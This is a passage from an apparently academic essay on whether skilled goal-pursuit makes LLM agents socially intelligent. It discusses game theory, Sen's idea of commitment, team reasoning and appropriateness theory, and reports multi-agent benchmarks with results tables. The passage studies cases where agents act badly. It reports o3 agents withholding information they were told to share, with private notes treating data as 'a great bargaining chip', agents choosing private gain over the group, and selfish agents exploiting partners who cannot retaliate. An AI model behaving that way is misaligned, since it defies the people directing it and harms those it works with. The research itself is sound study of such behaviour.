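The derivation assumes that the pair will keep meeting, that the partner will notice a defection, and that the partner can retaliate. Many social situations don't meet all three conditions.

Among strangers who will never meet again, w is 0 and each does better by defecting. Cooperation also breaks down if the players know which round is the last. Neither has a reason to cooperate in that round, so neither can be rewarded for cooperating in the one before, and so on back to the start. Axelrod gives the example of a manufacturer close to bankruptcy, whose best customers start refusing to pay and claim the goods are faulty. Reputation can partly replace repeated meetings, since a cheated stranger may warn others. But reputation and retaliation both require agents to recognise each other and remember what happened. An LLM agent will treat an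 old partner as a stranger unless its harness stores their past dealings.

Hidden acts raise the threshold. Suppose the colleague notices each defection only with probability q, and cooperates until she notices one. The same comparison as before now gives

w ≥ (T − R) ÷ [(T − R) + q(R − P)],

which is 1 ÷ (1 + q) with these payoffs. The threshold is 0.5 if she notices every defection, 0.8 if she notices one in four, and about 0.91 if she notices one in ten. If she never notices, no future is long enough to make a selfish agent cooperate.

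Mistakes also lower payoffs. If two tit-for-tat players each have even a small chance of making the wrong move, one mistake starts a long series of retaliations. In a long game, their average payoff falls towards 2.25 a round, compared with 3 without mistakes.

A powerless partner can't retaliate. A junior employee who has to give up the room whenever the agent asks, for example, can't punish it for asking too often. The agent earns 5 in every round by defecting and 3 by cooperating, whatever the value of w. Partial retaliation may not help, because it deters a selfish agent only if it pushes the agent's payoff below 3. Axelrod mentions one selfish reason for restraint, which is that an exploited partner may go bankrupt or disappear. This would lead the agent to treat the employee just well enough to keep her useful.

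A defender of the argument can correctly reply that an agent with a broader goal, such as the success of the whole office, would treat the junior employee properly. But the good treatment would then come from the goal. An equally skilful agent with a narrower goal would exploit her, so skill at pursuing goals doesn't determine how an agent treats people who can't retaliate.

### A test based on success

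In *Communicate-Predict-Act*, Shoresh, Kraus and Loewenstein (2026) turned the reward-based view into a test for LLM agents. Drawing on Silver and colleagues, they define social intelligence as the ability to achieve objectives while communicating with others over time, in groups of varying size and make-up and in settings that mix cooperation and competition. Their definition resembles Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo's performance formula but also requires communication.

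Their protocol, COMPACT, divides each round into three stages. The agents first exchange a limited number of messages in pairs. Each then privately predicts what every other player will do. Finally, all of them reason about their own moves and act at the same time. They play five games:

| Game | What the players do |
|---|---|
| **Coalition** | Form a group and agree how to divide the benefits |
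| **Scheduler** | Settle on one option, though each player ranks the options differently and failing to agree is worst for everyone |
| **Tragedy of the Commons** | Draw on a shared resource, such as a fishery, that lasts only if they restrain themselves |
| **Survivor** | Use limited ammunition to eliminate the others and be the last one standing |
| **HUPI** | Try to pick the highest whole number that nobody else picks |

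Eight models from 2025 played 928 games in groups of two to five. Shoresh and colleagues rated them with the Elo system, which is familiar from chess. Every model starts at 1500, and the ratings are then fitted so that the gap between two models predicts which of them will earn more:

P(i beats j) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((r_j − r_i) ÷ 400))

Here r_i and r_j are the two ratings.

| Model | Overall | Coalition | Scheduler | Tragedy | Survivor | HUPI |
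|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5** | 1603 | 1680 | 1539 | 1686 | 1566 | 1647 |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 1551 | 1516 | 1645 | 1594 | 1479 | 1573 |
| **GPT-OSS 120B** | 1523 | 1556 | 1541 | 1529 | 1477 | 1536 |
| **Kimi-K2** | 1514 | 1588 | 1556 | 1462 | 1536 | 1443 |
| **GPT-OSS 20B** | 1488 | 1479 | 1474 | 1469 | 1424 | 1581 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite** | 1462 | 1479 | 1472 | 1472 | 1446 | 1403 |
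| **Qwen3-30B** | 1435 | 1411 | 1403 | 1464 | 1423 | 1410 |
| **Mistral Small 24B** | 1420 | 1409 | 1459 | 1396 | 1396 | 1362 |

GPT-5, in first place, is rated 183 points above Mistral Small, in last place, which gives it about a 74% chance of earning more. GPT-5 came first in four games but only fourth in Scheduler, which calls for compromise. Shoresh and colleagues use AUC, a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction, to measure how well the ratings predict results. The overall ratings scored 0.67, and allowing for each model's strengths in particular games raised this only to 0.69. A single scale therefore predicts results better than guessing but leaves much unexplained.

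The models differed much less when they played the same games without exchanging messages. Shoresh and colleagues take this as a sign that the games measure social ability and not only analytic skill. The result does suggest that the stronger models got much of their advantage from talking, even though game theorists would class most of these messages as cheap talk. But a model may also write more persuasive messages because it is better at language in general. Comparing the ratings with scores on non-social tasks would help separate the two explanations.

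The experiment also can't show that reward is enough for social intelligence, because it defines social intelligence as success at earning reward. It didn't test whether agents learn social skills by pursuing reward, since it used models that were already trained.

### What went with winning

Shoresh and colleagues then looked for behaviors associated with success. They measured each player's *theory of mind* by how accurately it predicted the others' moves, and its *transparency* by how accurately the others predicted its moves. *Assertiveness* was how much a player's moves harmed the others. An LLM judge, GPT-5 mini, rated four more features from 0 to 3: how much a player's messages changed the others' reasoning (*influence*), how much the others' messages changed the player's reasoning (*amenability*), how far ahead the player planned, and how well it learned from earlier rounds.

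They used the differences between two players on these measures to predict which of them earned more, and tested the predictions on models they had not used to fit the weights. The AUC was 0.75 with one set of weights for all games and 0.82 with separate weights for each game. These scores are less impressive than they look next to the Elo ratings' 0.67, because the measures come from the same match as the result. They describe how a player won rather than forecast that it would. Some also overlap with the result. In Tragedy of the Commons, for example, assertiveness is the share of the resource that a player takes, which is nearly the same as its payoff.

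Influence and transparency were the best predictors of success, followed by learning (adaptability) and assertiveness. Theory of mind and planning were the weakest predictors. Shoresh and colleagues suggest that it may be better to talk, influence events and adapt than to overthink the situation.

The result for transparency fits Axelrod's view that tit for tat did well partly because other players could easily understand it. But transparency in this sense is different from honesty, since an agent that attacks in every round is perfectly transparent.

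The low weight for theory of mind is more surprising. *MINDGAMES* (2026), which introduces another arena of games for LLM agents, calls theory of mind a prerequisite for effective interaction. The low weight is consistent with this claim if all eight models predicted others well enough to play. Small differences in accuracy might then not decide who won, even though a model without this ability would have done terribly. A regression on only competent players can't show whether the ability is necessary.

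Amenability was associated with worse performance. A player who is easily persuaded will often lose a competitive game. But a colleague who changes her plans after hearing a good reason is also amenable, and most people would call that socially intelligent. If social intelligence is defined by winning, openness to persuasion counts as a weakness whenever it loses points, however good the reason was.

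Much of this analysis depends on the judge. To check it, Shoresh and colleagues had a second model, Qwen3 Max, score the same material. The two judges gave identical scores in 54% of 25,847 cases and were within one point of each other in 81%. In the remaining 19%, they differed by at least two points on a scale from 0 to 3. Random scoring errors usually make a measure look less important than it is, so they could partly explain the low weight for planning but are unlikely to have produced the high weight for influence.

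A bias that both judges share would be more serious, because agreement between them couldn't reveal it. For example, both might see influence wherever a player's written reasoning mentions a message, even if the player had already decided what to do. Shoresh and colleagues point out that the influence scores predicted final results even though the judge saw only one round at a time, which suggests that the scores contain real information. But that information may not be about influence, since a player that is doing well in a round may simply look influential. The researchers plan to compare the judge's scores with human ratings.

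### Winning and doing well together

A player can do well without earning more than its partner. In the short version of *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod stresses that tit for tat won the tournaments without outscoring any of its partners. It won because its partners cooperated with it and both sides scored well. If players try only to outscore each other, the repeated prisoner's dilemma becomes a purely competitive game in which constant defection is the best strategy. Axelrod therefore recommends comparing a strategy's score with what a different strategy would have earned with the same partner.

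COMPACT partly follows this advice. Its ratings combine comparisons between players in the same game with comparisons between players in "parallel games", where each plays the same type of game against identical opponents. Shoresh and colleagues added the parallel games because a player can lower everyone's score, including its own, and still finish level with or ahead of the others. For example, a constant defector playing against a tit-for-tat player wins the first round 5 to 0, then both earn 1 a round, so the defector finishes ahead. In a parallel game, a second tit-for-tat player would have earned 3 a round with the same partner, so the parallel comparison correctly ranks the defector lower.

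Parallel games don't help if the agent gains at its partner's expense. With a partner that always cooperates, a defector earns 5 a round and the partner earns 0, while a cooperator and its partner earn 3 each. The parallel comparison favours the defector, although the pair earns 5 in total instead of 6. Both kinds of comparison also ignore the size of the difference, so catching one more fish than a rival counts as much as catching twice as many.

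Researchers could use the same parallel games to measure how an agent affects its group. They would swap one model for another, keep the co-players fixed, and compare the co-players' earnings. A model that scored well only by taking from the others would lose its advantage on this measure.

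## The case that it is not enough

Repeated dealings give a selfish agent a reason to treat a colleague well, but only as long as the colleague can notice bad treatment and respond to it. Someone who thinks pursuing goals well is enough can accept this limit and answer that the agent needs better goals, not a different way of thinking. Critics from economics, game theory and the study of norms disagree, arguing that finding the best means to one's ends does not account for what people do when they keep a promise, settle on a joint plan or follow a custom.

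### Keeping a promise at a cost

In 1881 the economist Edgeworth wrote that the first principle of economics is that self-interest alone moves every agent, although he thought most people of his day were only "impure" egoists. Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, asked why economists kept building on an assumption that Edgeworth himself did not believe. Part of the answer was that Edgeworth had considered only two motives, self-interest and the happiness of everyone. He argued that people at war or in trade do not aim at the happiness of everyone, and concluded that they must be self-interested. Sen pointed out that families, friends, local communities and social classes also make claims on people, and that these lie between the claims of oneself and the claims of all.

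Sen's main objection depends on the difference between sympathy and commitment. Suppose a woman gives up the meeting room because her colleague's disappointment would spoil her own afternoon. She acts from sympathy, and her choice is, on balance, the best one for her. If she would have a better afternoon with the room, even after counting any guilt, but gives it up because she promised to, she acts from commitment, which separates what a person chooses from what is good for her. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, calls sympathy less "seditious" than commitment for the orthodox theory of rational choice. A theorist can easily count a friend's happiness among the things a person enjoys, but can't treat commitment the same way.

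Economists usually give a person one preference ordering, a ranking of outcomes from best to worst. Sen complains that they expect this ranking to reflect the person's interests, represent his welfare, summarise what he thinks he should do and describe what he chooses. Sen writes that someone who had no use for the distinctions between these things could be perfectly consistent, but "must be a bit of a fool".

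The argument needs two premises. The first is that people sometimes choose, out of commitment, what they know is worse for them. The second is that getting along with others requires telling such choices apart from choices that serve the chooser. For example, an agent promises a colleague a meeting room for Thursday, then keeps its word when an important client asks to visit the agent's own team that day. A ranking of outcomes that matches this choice puts "colleague has the room" above "own team has the room", and an agent that never needed the room would have the same ranking. But the two agents should act differently afterwards. The one that gave something up can fairly ask for the room next week, and it should warn its manager about the client. If the colleague were the one who gave way, an agent that understood other people through a single ranking would conclude that she hadn't wanted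 the room much and would ask her to give way again.

A defender can reply that an agent that chooses by a single ranking of outcomes can still represent its team's interests, its promises and the colleague's needs separately, then weigh them to decide which outcome to rank first. It can also describe outcomes more finely, so that "own team has the room" and "own team has the room because the agent broke a promise" rank differently.

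This reply is right about choice. Sen's argument doesn't show that a utility maximiser can't keep promises. It does count against an agent that measures a social situation only by its expected score, because that agent would not know when it had made a sacrifice or received one. LLM agents have at least read about sacrifice, duty and self-interest, so they have the words for Sen's distinctions. Experiments are needed to find out whether the distinctions affect what they do.

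### Choosing together

Commitment creates a difficulty when a person's interests conflict with what she owes to others, but coordination can be difficult even when nobody's interests conflict. Suppose two agents must each pick one of two rooms to meet in, without communicating. They get 2 each if both pick the good room, 1 each if both pick the poor room, and nothing if they pick different rooms. Game theorists call this the Hi-Lo game.

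| | Other chooses High | Other chooses Low |
|---|---|---|
| **Choose High** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Choose Low** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Best-response reasoning doesn't establish that an agent should choose High, even though High looks like the obvious choice. If p is the probability that the other agent chooses High, choosing High has an expected payoff of 2p and choosing Low has 1 − p, so High is better if p is more than 1/3. To determine p, the agent has to predict the other's choice, and the other faces the same problem. If each is certain that the other will choose Low, each does best to choose Low. Both High-High and Low-Low are Nash equilibria, and the theory gives no reason to expect one rather than the other.

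Caring about each other doesn't help. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, consider players who value a weighted average of the two payoffs:

λ × own payoff + (1 − λ) × other's payoff

Both players always receive the same amount in Hi-Lo, so this average equals the original payoff whatever λ is, and two altruists face the same payoff table as two egoists. Yet nearly everyone who plays the game in experiments chooses High.

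Bacharach and Sugden developed different versions of *team reasoning* to try to explain why that choice is rational. A player who reasons individually asks what she wants and what she should do to get it, given what she expects from the other player. A team reasoner asks what *we* want and what her part in it should be. She finds the combination of choices that is best for the group and, if there is only one, does her part. In Hi-Lo, that combination is High-High, so she can choose High without first needing a prediction of the other player that depends on the other player's prediction of her.

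If High is the rational choice, and players can't arrive at it through individual best-response reasoning even when they care about each other, then acting rationally among others takes more than each agent pursuing its own goals.

Gold and Colman call the natural reply fallacious. In that reply, a player who knows nothing about her partner can treat the partner's choice as random. High then has an expected payoff of ½ × 2 = 1, and Low has ½ × 1 = ½, so she should choose High without any thought of "we". But the partner can follow the same argument. If it is valid, the partner will choose High for certain, which contradicts the assumption that the choice is random.

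One version, cognitive hierarchy theory, avoids the contradiction. It assumes that players differ in how many steps ahead they think. The simplest players choose at random, those one level up choose the best response to random players, the next level responds to them, and so on. Everyone above the bottom level chooses High. Gold and Colman accept that this may describe how people behave, but deny that it is rational by the standards of game theory, because players at each level can be wrong about how the others think.

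That seems a demanding standard for an agent in the real world. High is the better choice as long as the agent thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that its partner will choose it, and an agent that has read how people play Hi-Lo has good reason to think the chance is far higher. Hi-Lo exposes a gap in the theory of perfectly rational players, but an ordinary goal-pursuing agent with some evidence about its partners will have little trouble choosing High.

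The stag hunt is a harder case for the reply. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a hare alone. In the version Gold and Colman use, each hunter gets 9 if both go for the stag and 7 if both go for hares. If they split up, the hare hunter gets 8 and the stag hunter gets 0. Against a random partner, the stag is worth 4.5 and the hare 7.5, so assuming a random partner, which led to the best outcome in Hi-Lo, here leads to the worse equilibrium. If the partner goes for the stag with probability p, going for the stag is better only if 9p > 8p + 7(1 − p), so p must be above 7/8. Two team reasoners who know that they are both team reasoners go for the stag.

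Talking beforehand may not help individual reasoners much. Gold and Colman report the game theorist Aumann's argument that a hunter who plans to go for hares still wants her partner to go for the stag, because she then gets 8 instead of 7. She would say "let's hunt the stag" whatever she planned to do, so her partner learns nothing from hearing it. People who treat such an agreement as a joint plan do better than people who analyse it this way.

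Team reasoners can also do badly, depending on the version of the theory. In the prisoner's dilemma, the players' total points are higher if one cooperates than if neither does. In Bacharach's theory, a team reasoner who aims for the highest total therefore cooperates even with someone who is sure to defect, and ends up with nothing herself. Sugden's team reasoners join in only if they have reason to believe that the others will too, and only if everyone benefits. His version is closer to how most people treat a partner who has stopped doing their share.

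Gold and Colman see large and probably insuperable problems with showing that an agent's own goals require it to adopt team reasoning, which means thinking as "we" rather than "I". Judging which way of thinking is better requires a standpoint from which to evaluate the results. Choosing the individual's standpoint assumes that individuals' goals come first, while choosing the group's assumes that the group's goals do. They think the reasons for identifying with a group are more likely to be moral.

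Team reasoning is therefore still a form of instrumental rationality, since a team reasoner looks for the best means to an end. But it shows that the instruction to pursue goals well is incomplete until someone has settled whose goals they are. A manager who tells an agent to "get the room" has probably not said whether it acts for her, her team or the whole office, and the agent won't find out by becoming better at planning.

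### Doing what someone like me does

Both arguments so far concern agents that compare outcomes, but perhaps people mostly don't do this. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) models human decisions as answers to three questions from the political scientists March and Olsen: What kind of situation is this? What kind of person am I? What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?

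Their proposed mechanism works much like a language model. A person observes something, recalls relevant memories and uses both to work out what the situation is and who she is in it. She then predicts what someone like her would do next, and does it. Suppose Alice is hungry, likes apples and sees an apple and a banana on the table. The likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save it for him, the likely continuation changes to eating the banana. A memory that eating apples is forbidden would have the same effect here, but it would also change what she does on many other occasions.

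A reward maximiser would instead list the available actions, estimate the value of each one's consequences and choose the action with the highest value. In the formal model by Leibo and colleagues, the environment sends people observations and changes in response to their actions, but it contains no reward. Bob's request changes what Alice does by changing the pattern she continues. She doesn't have to calculate that Bob will be angry, or even that his disappointment would make her unhappy.

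Leibo and colleagues think this fits how people follow norms, many of which are arbitrary. A community could have settled on a different colour for funerals or a different hand for greetings, and nothing of material importance would change. Yet people take such norms very seriously. Religious dissenters once accepted persecution rather than make the sign of the cross with three fingers instead of two. An agent that considered only the material consequences would have no reason to prefer one version of such a norm to another.

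The argument is that much of proper conduct depends on conventions that an agent can't derive from the payoffs, and that people follow these conventions by recognising situations and roles rather than by comparing outcomes. There is a good reply to the first claim. People who break a norm meet with disapproval, gossip or exclusion, which Leibo and colleagues call sanctions. Sanctions are consequences, so a skilled maximiser that predicts them will wear black to a funeral to avoid them.

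The reply works less well in private. In an example that Leibo and colleagues borrow from the philosopher Railton, a traveller called Martha spends the night in her friend Kim's spare room. Looking for something to read, she passes over Kim's diaries without a thought and settles for a dull collection of stories, although the diaries would interest her much more and Kim is unlikely to find out. Yet in the morning she helps herself to food from Kim's fridge. Fear of sanctions doesn't easily explain the difference, but knowing how a guest and friend behaves does. Including guilt about reading the diaries in Martha's utility doesn't seem to fit the story either, because she never weighs that guilt against the pleasure.

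The theory of appropriateness has its own weakness, because predicting what people like oneself do is not the same as knowing what one ought to do. If negotiators usually mislead their rivals, an agent that continues the pattern will too. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that shared standards can stabilise bad behaviour as well as good. An agent's answer to the second question also depends on its instructions, so an agent described in its prompt as a ruthless dealmaker may complete a very different pattern from one described as a helpful colleague.

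The theory also allows for calculation, since one of the intermediate questions a person asks may be what it would be rational to do. But it also lets a role or a request change conduct directly, whereas for a pure reward maximiser these features matter only if they change what is likely to happen.

### Putting social concern into the utility function

There is a general reply to all three arguments. If promises, groups or norms matter to an agent, its designer can include them in the utility function, and the agent can then maximise as before. Economists have worked out one version precisely. Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, describe an agent that is partly selfish and partly concerned with what would be right if everyone did the same. In a two-player game, its utility is

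u(x, y) = (1 − κ) × π(x, y) + κ × π(x, x).

Here x is the agent's strategy, y is the other player's, and π is the agent's payoff. The first term is what the agent will get, and the second is what it would get if the other player also chose x. The weight κ (kappa) runs from 0, for a purely selfish agent, to 1, for one that considers only what would happen if both players chose x. Alger and Weibull show that, when players can't see each other's preferences, evolution favours such mixtures of selfishness and morality, even though success in their model depends only on payoffs.

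Suppose first that the other player cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. If the agent also cooperates, both terms of its utility use a payoff of 3, so its utility is 3. If it defects, it receives 5 but would receive 1 if both defected, so its utility is 5(1 − κ) + κ = 5 − 4κ. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if 3 ≥ 5 − 4κ, which means κ ≥ 1/2.

If the other player defects, cooperating gives 0 but would give 3 if both players cooperated, so its utility is 3κ. Defecting gives 1 in either case, so its utility is 1. Cooperating is therefore at least as good as defecting if κ ≥ 1/3.

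| Weight κ | Best choice against a cooperator | Best choice against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| **Below 1/3** | Defect | Defect |
| **Between 1/3 and 1/2** | Defect | Cooperate |
| **Above 1/2** | Cooperate | Cooperate |

A sufficiently moral agent cooperates in a single game with a stranger, without any threat of retaliation. It can also solve Hi-Lo, which altruism could not do. Even if the agent expects its partner to choose Low, it chooses High whenever κ is above 1/2, because High has a utility of 2κ and Low has a utility of 1.

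But the formula makes the agent more principled without making it more responsive to its partner. The table has no row in which the agent cooperates with cooperators and defects against defectors, as most people would. In the middle row it does the reverse, exploiting cooperators and giving in to defectors. A simple altruist, which adds a fraction of its partner's payoff to its own, does the same if the fraction is between 1/4 and 2/3. In Hi-Lo, a strongly moral agent goes to the good room even when it knows its partner is waiting in the poor one, and both get nothing.

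The flaw partly disappears if the players move in turn. A strategy is then a plan for every position, such as "cooperate first, return cooperation, and answer defection with defection". If both players follow this plan, neither ever defects, so the rule for answering defection does not lower the moral term, and it still protects the agent from players who do defect.

### Training an agent on moral preferences

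*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* tested whether fine-tuning could give a language model such a utility function. The researchers trained two versions of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on 400 worked examples each. One was trained on purely selfish choices and the other on the choices of a homo moralis with κ = 1/2. Each example contained a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first, a calculation of the best plan, and the answer. They then ran 50 sessions with each model on six versions of the game and compared the results with those of 112 people in an earlier experiment. The percentages show how often each group cooperated.

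| | Moving first | After the other cooperated | After the other defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 30% | 31% | 6% |
| **GPT-4o, unmodified** | 97% | 98% | 2% |
| **Selfish version** | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| **Moral version** | 98% | 89% | 6% |

The selfish version learned to exploit anyone who cooperated. It also always cooperated when it moved first, which was a mistake by its own standards, given its stated predictions of how others would respond. The researchers suspect that the training examples accidentally caused this.

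On average, the moral version behaves much like the unmodified model, but the two differ when the payoffs change. In one variant of the game, mutual cooperation gives each player 45, while a lone defector gets 90 and a lone cooperator 10. Each player is equally likely to move first or second, so if everyone exploited the first mover, players would average 50, more than they would get by cooperating. In this variant, the moral version returned cooperation only 32% of the time, against 90% for the unmodified model. The researchers conclude that the moral version wasn't cooperating blindly.

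The fine-tuned agent didn't follow the formula exactly either. In another version of the game, mutual cooperation pays 55 and the other two payoffs are still 90 and 10. The moral term then favours returning cooperation by 5 points, but the selfish term favours defection by about 16, given how often the agent expected others to cooperate. An exact homo moralis with κ = 1/2 would therefore defect, but the fine-tuned agent cooperated every time.

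The researchers also estimated κ from the choices. The estimate for the moral version was 0.41, fairly close to the 0.5 used in its training. The estimate for the selfish version was 0.17, although its training examples had a κ of 0, and the estimate for the unmodified model was 0.05. Taken literally, these last two figures mean that selfish training made the model more Kantian. The estimate is unreliable when an agent expects others to play roughly as it does, because the two terms of the formula then give nearly the same number. The researchers present the figures as summaries of behaviour, not as findings about the model's preferences.

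Describing the preferences in a prompt did not have the same effect. When the researchers told unmodified GPT-4o that it was purely self-interested, or that it balanced self-interest against Kantian concerns, it cooperated at high rates and did not adjust properly to the payoffs.

The training did carry over to other settings, though not always as the formula implies. In a simulated market with two sellers, the moral version charged the lowest prices, whether the prompt hinted at collusion or stressed competition. By the formula, a homo moralis seller should charge more than a selfish one, because each seller earns more if both keep prices high. The training seems to have instilled a broader idea of moral conduct than the one in the equation, perhaps because the model already associated morality with fair prices.

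In questions about self-driving cars, having a family member on board made the selfish version less willing to buy a car that would sacrifice its passengers to save more pedestrians. The moral version's answers stayed the same whoever was in the car. People disagree about whether family ties should matter here, but if they should, the selfish version was more socially sensitive.

### Good agents in bad combinations

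Even a well-chosen utility function belongs to one agent, and the reply assumes that improving agents one by one will improve how they interact. Tennenholtz and Madmon (2026) argue in *Artificial Social Intelligence* that it often won't. The clearest evidence they describe is research on lending. A lender can meet a common standard of fairness, equal opportunity, by approving the same share of creditworthy applicants from every group. But the research shows that when applicants can go to several lenders, a market of individually fair lenders can still treat groups unequally.

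Suppose two lenders each approve half of the creditworthy applicants in group A and half of those in group B. In group A their decisions are independent, so 75% of these applicants get at least one offer. In group B the lenders always approve the same people, so only 50% do. Neither lender has broken the rule, and neither could find the problem by checking only its own decisions.

Tennenholtz and Madmon also describe experiments in which language models bargain with each other. No model does best against every opponent, so the right choice for one side depends on which model the other side uses. Giving both sides the same model doesn't always produce the best deals overall, and the two sides don't always end up with the same model when each picks the one that serves it best. They also cite a search experiment in which one company's software rewrites documents and another's ranks them. A rewriting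 agent built on the Llama model scored 0.640 for moving its documents up the list when Llama also did the ranking, but only 0.084 when an older keyword-based system did. This shows that an agent's success depends on the system it interacts with, though a publisher's higher ranking isn't necessarily good for the people searching.

Even if each lender's utility function included the fairness of the whole market, a lender would still need to know what its competitors decide, and it might be unable to correct the result alone. Tennenholtz and Madmon therefore want researchers to study and design the rules under which agents interact as well as the agents themselves. Their argument doesn't refute instrumental rationality, but it shows that giving each agent decent goals may not be enough to produce a decent outcome.

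### Whether the reply wins

A theorist with enough freedom in choosing the utility function can represent almost any consistent behaviour as maximisation, which Sen saw as the trouble with the idea. Economists of his time often said that a person who chose x over y had "revealed" a preference for x, and they defined utility as a number that represents such preferences. Sen called this approach "a robust piece of evasion". Under this definition, an egoist, an altruist and a class-conscious militant all maximise utility if they are consistent.

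It isn't completely empty, because choices can be inconsistent. Sen doubted that inconsistency was easy to test for in people, since a person who chooses differently next month may only have changed her tastes. LLM agents are easier to test, because researchers can put the same question to the same model in fifty separate conversations, none of which affects the others.

But an agent can be consistent without being socially intelligent. A con artist who befriends pensioners may be more consistent than his victims. If a defender adds a term for promises after seeing an agent keep one, and a term for friendship after seeing it favour a friend, the utility function only records what the agent did. The claim that pursuing goals well is enough then becomes as trivial as the version of the reward hypothesis that Silver and colleagues set aside. The reply shows that a utility function can represent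 social conduct, but it gives no reason to expect that an agent will behave well because it is good at reaching whatever goals it has.

A utility function specified in advance makes testable predictions. If it depends only on the points each player receives, as it does for a selfish agent, a simple altruist or a homo moralis, then a change that leaves the points and the agent's expectations the same cannot change which choice is best. For example, an agent that moves second in a prisoner's dilemma and knows its partner has cooperated has nothing left to predict. If it cooperates in return more often after promising to do so, and the game ends there with nobody watching, no utility function over points alone can explain the difference.

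A defender can respond by giving the agent a preference for keeping its word. This is a reasonable hypothesis that an experimenter can test. The agent should keep its promise when breaking it would earn a little more, perhaps break it when doing so would earn a great deal more, and be willing to defect once its partner releases it from the promise. An agent that had only learned to cooperate whenever the word "promise" appears would keep cooperating after the release.

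## Telling lack of ability from failure to cooperate

Suppose a colleague asks an agent to release a meeting room that its team no longer needs, and the room stays booked. The agent may have tried to cancel the booking and used the wrong command. It may not have recognized the message as a request. Or it may have understood the request and kept the room anyway. The result is the same in all three cases, so it doesn't show whether the agent was incompetent, confused or unwilling.

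Transcripts sometimes help show whether agents were unable to cooperate or chose not to. In one failed run from *CollabSim* (2026), a set of controlled team experiments, ten agents had to make and trade shapes. One of them described the team as "active but fragmented", and another gave up trading and made five kinds of shape itself. These agents never found a plan for the group. In a failed run of an investment game, the agents discussed their options and agreed that the guaranteed return on private investments was "too reliable to risk on the group pot". They understood each other well and still chose private gain. But agents don't always write down why they did something, and what they write may not be the real reason. A stronger test is to remove one part of the job at a time and measure what changes.

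### An experiment in which sharing is free

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, ran such a test in a setting where agents lose nothing by helping. Ten agents, all using the same model, play the staff of a company for twenty rounds. Each agent starts with different pieces of information, such as sales figures and budgets, out of 100 in total. An agent always has two tasks, each requiring four particular pieces. A public directory lists who holds what. On its turn, an agent can request pieces, send pieces to others and submit finished tasks, as often as it likes. The sender of a piece keeps a copy.

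An agent earns $10,000 for each task it submits, and the group's revenue is the sum of all ten agents' earnings. The prompt tells every agent to maximise the overall revenue and to cooperate, so an agent that follows its instructions should share whatever others ask for. Sending a piece can raise another agent's earnings without changing the sender's own, so even a purely selfish agent would gain nothing directly by refusing. This makes the setting much easier than a social dilemma, where cooperating reduces an agent's own earnings.

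The best policy is to request every missing piece, answer every request, and submit each task as soon as it is ready. An agent that requests pieces in one round can normally submit its two tasks in the next, so ten agents finish about 200 tasks in twenty rounds (10 agents × 2 tasks × 10 two-round cycles). A program that followed this policy finished 204, because some pieces had already spread by the time an agent needed them. Yadav and colleagues use 204 as the ceiling.

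The eight models they tested, most of them from 2025, fell short of it by very different amounts. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 161 tasks and OpenAI's o3 only 34, while the weaker o3-mini completed 103. Results barely correlated with the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes (r = 0.16). Eight models are too few to rule out a strong relationship in either direction, but the gap between o3 and o3-mini still needs explaining.

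### Automating one side of the exchange

To find out why the weaker groups failed, Yadav and colleagues automated parts of the exchange. In one condition, the system sent all the requests, so no agent could fail to get a piece by forgetting to ask for it. The agents still had to answer requests and submit tasks, and Yadav and colleagues treat this as a test of cooperation. In the other condition, the system answered every request truthfully, so no agent could withhold anything. The agents only had to ask for the right pieces and submit their tasks, which makes this a test of competence. The table gives the tasks completed as a percentage of the ceiling.

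| Model | No automation | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| **o3** | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| **o3-mini** | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| **GPT-5-mini** | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 79% | 99% | 89% |

The first three models did very well once they no longer depended on each other's answers, so they knew how to request pieces and submit tasks. They did badly when the system made the requests and they had to supply the answers. Yadav and colleagues conclude that these models failed mainly at cooperation. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, shared almost everything the system asked for and lost more through their own incomplete requests.

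The agents' notes support this reading for o3. Each agent had to write "private thoughts" every round, and one o3 agent wrote that a piece would make "a great bargaining chip". Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these notes for phrases about withholding information, using it as leverage or putting the agent's own tasks first. They found such phrases in 39% of o3's notes, 8% of GPT-5-mini's, and none of Claude Sonnet 4's or Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

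A selfish agent has some reason to bargain here. It loses nothing by sending a single message, but the agents deal with each other for twenty rounds and remember what happened, so it might hope to get more by trading pieces than by giving them away. An agent might also share for selfish reasons. One Gemini 2.5 Pro agent noted that it was answering requests first "to build goodwill". So the experiment can show that Gemini shares, but not that it shares because it was told to help the group.

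### A bonus, a protocol and a hidden scoreboard

Yadav and colleagues then tried three remedies. The first was a bonus of $1,000 for each piece an agent shared, which gives even a selfish agent a reason to share. Another was an explicit protocol, which told the agents to request what they need, send what others request and submit tasks once they are ready. The last hid the scoreboard of every agent's revenue, in case it was making the agents compete. These are the tasks completed, out of about 204:

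| Model | No change | Bonus | Protocol | Hidden scoreboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **o3** | 34 | 100 | 63 | 42 |
| **o3-mini** | 103 | 123 | 129 | 133 |
| **GPT-5-mini** | 79 | 137 | 157 | 117 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 132 | 126 | 140 | 112 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 161 | 163 | 165 | 162 |

The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, as one would expect if o3 had been withholding information because sharing earned it nothing. The two models that already shared well hardly responded to the bonus. Hiding the scoreboard helped the three weaker groups and seemed to hurt Claude Sonnet 4, though with five runs per condition that drop may be due to chance.

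### Unwilling or overloaded?

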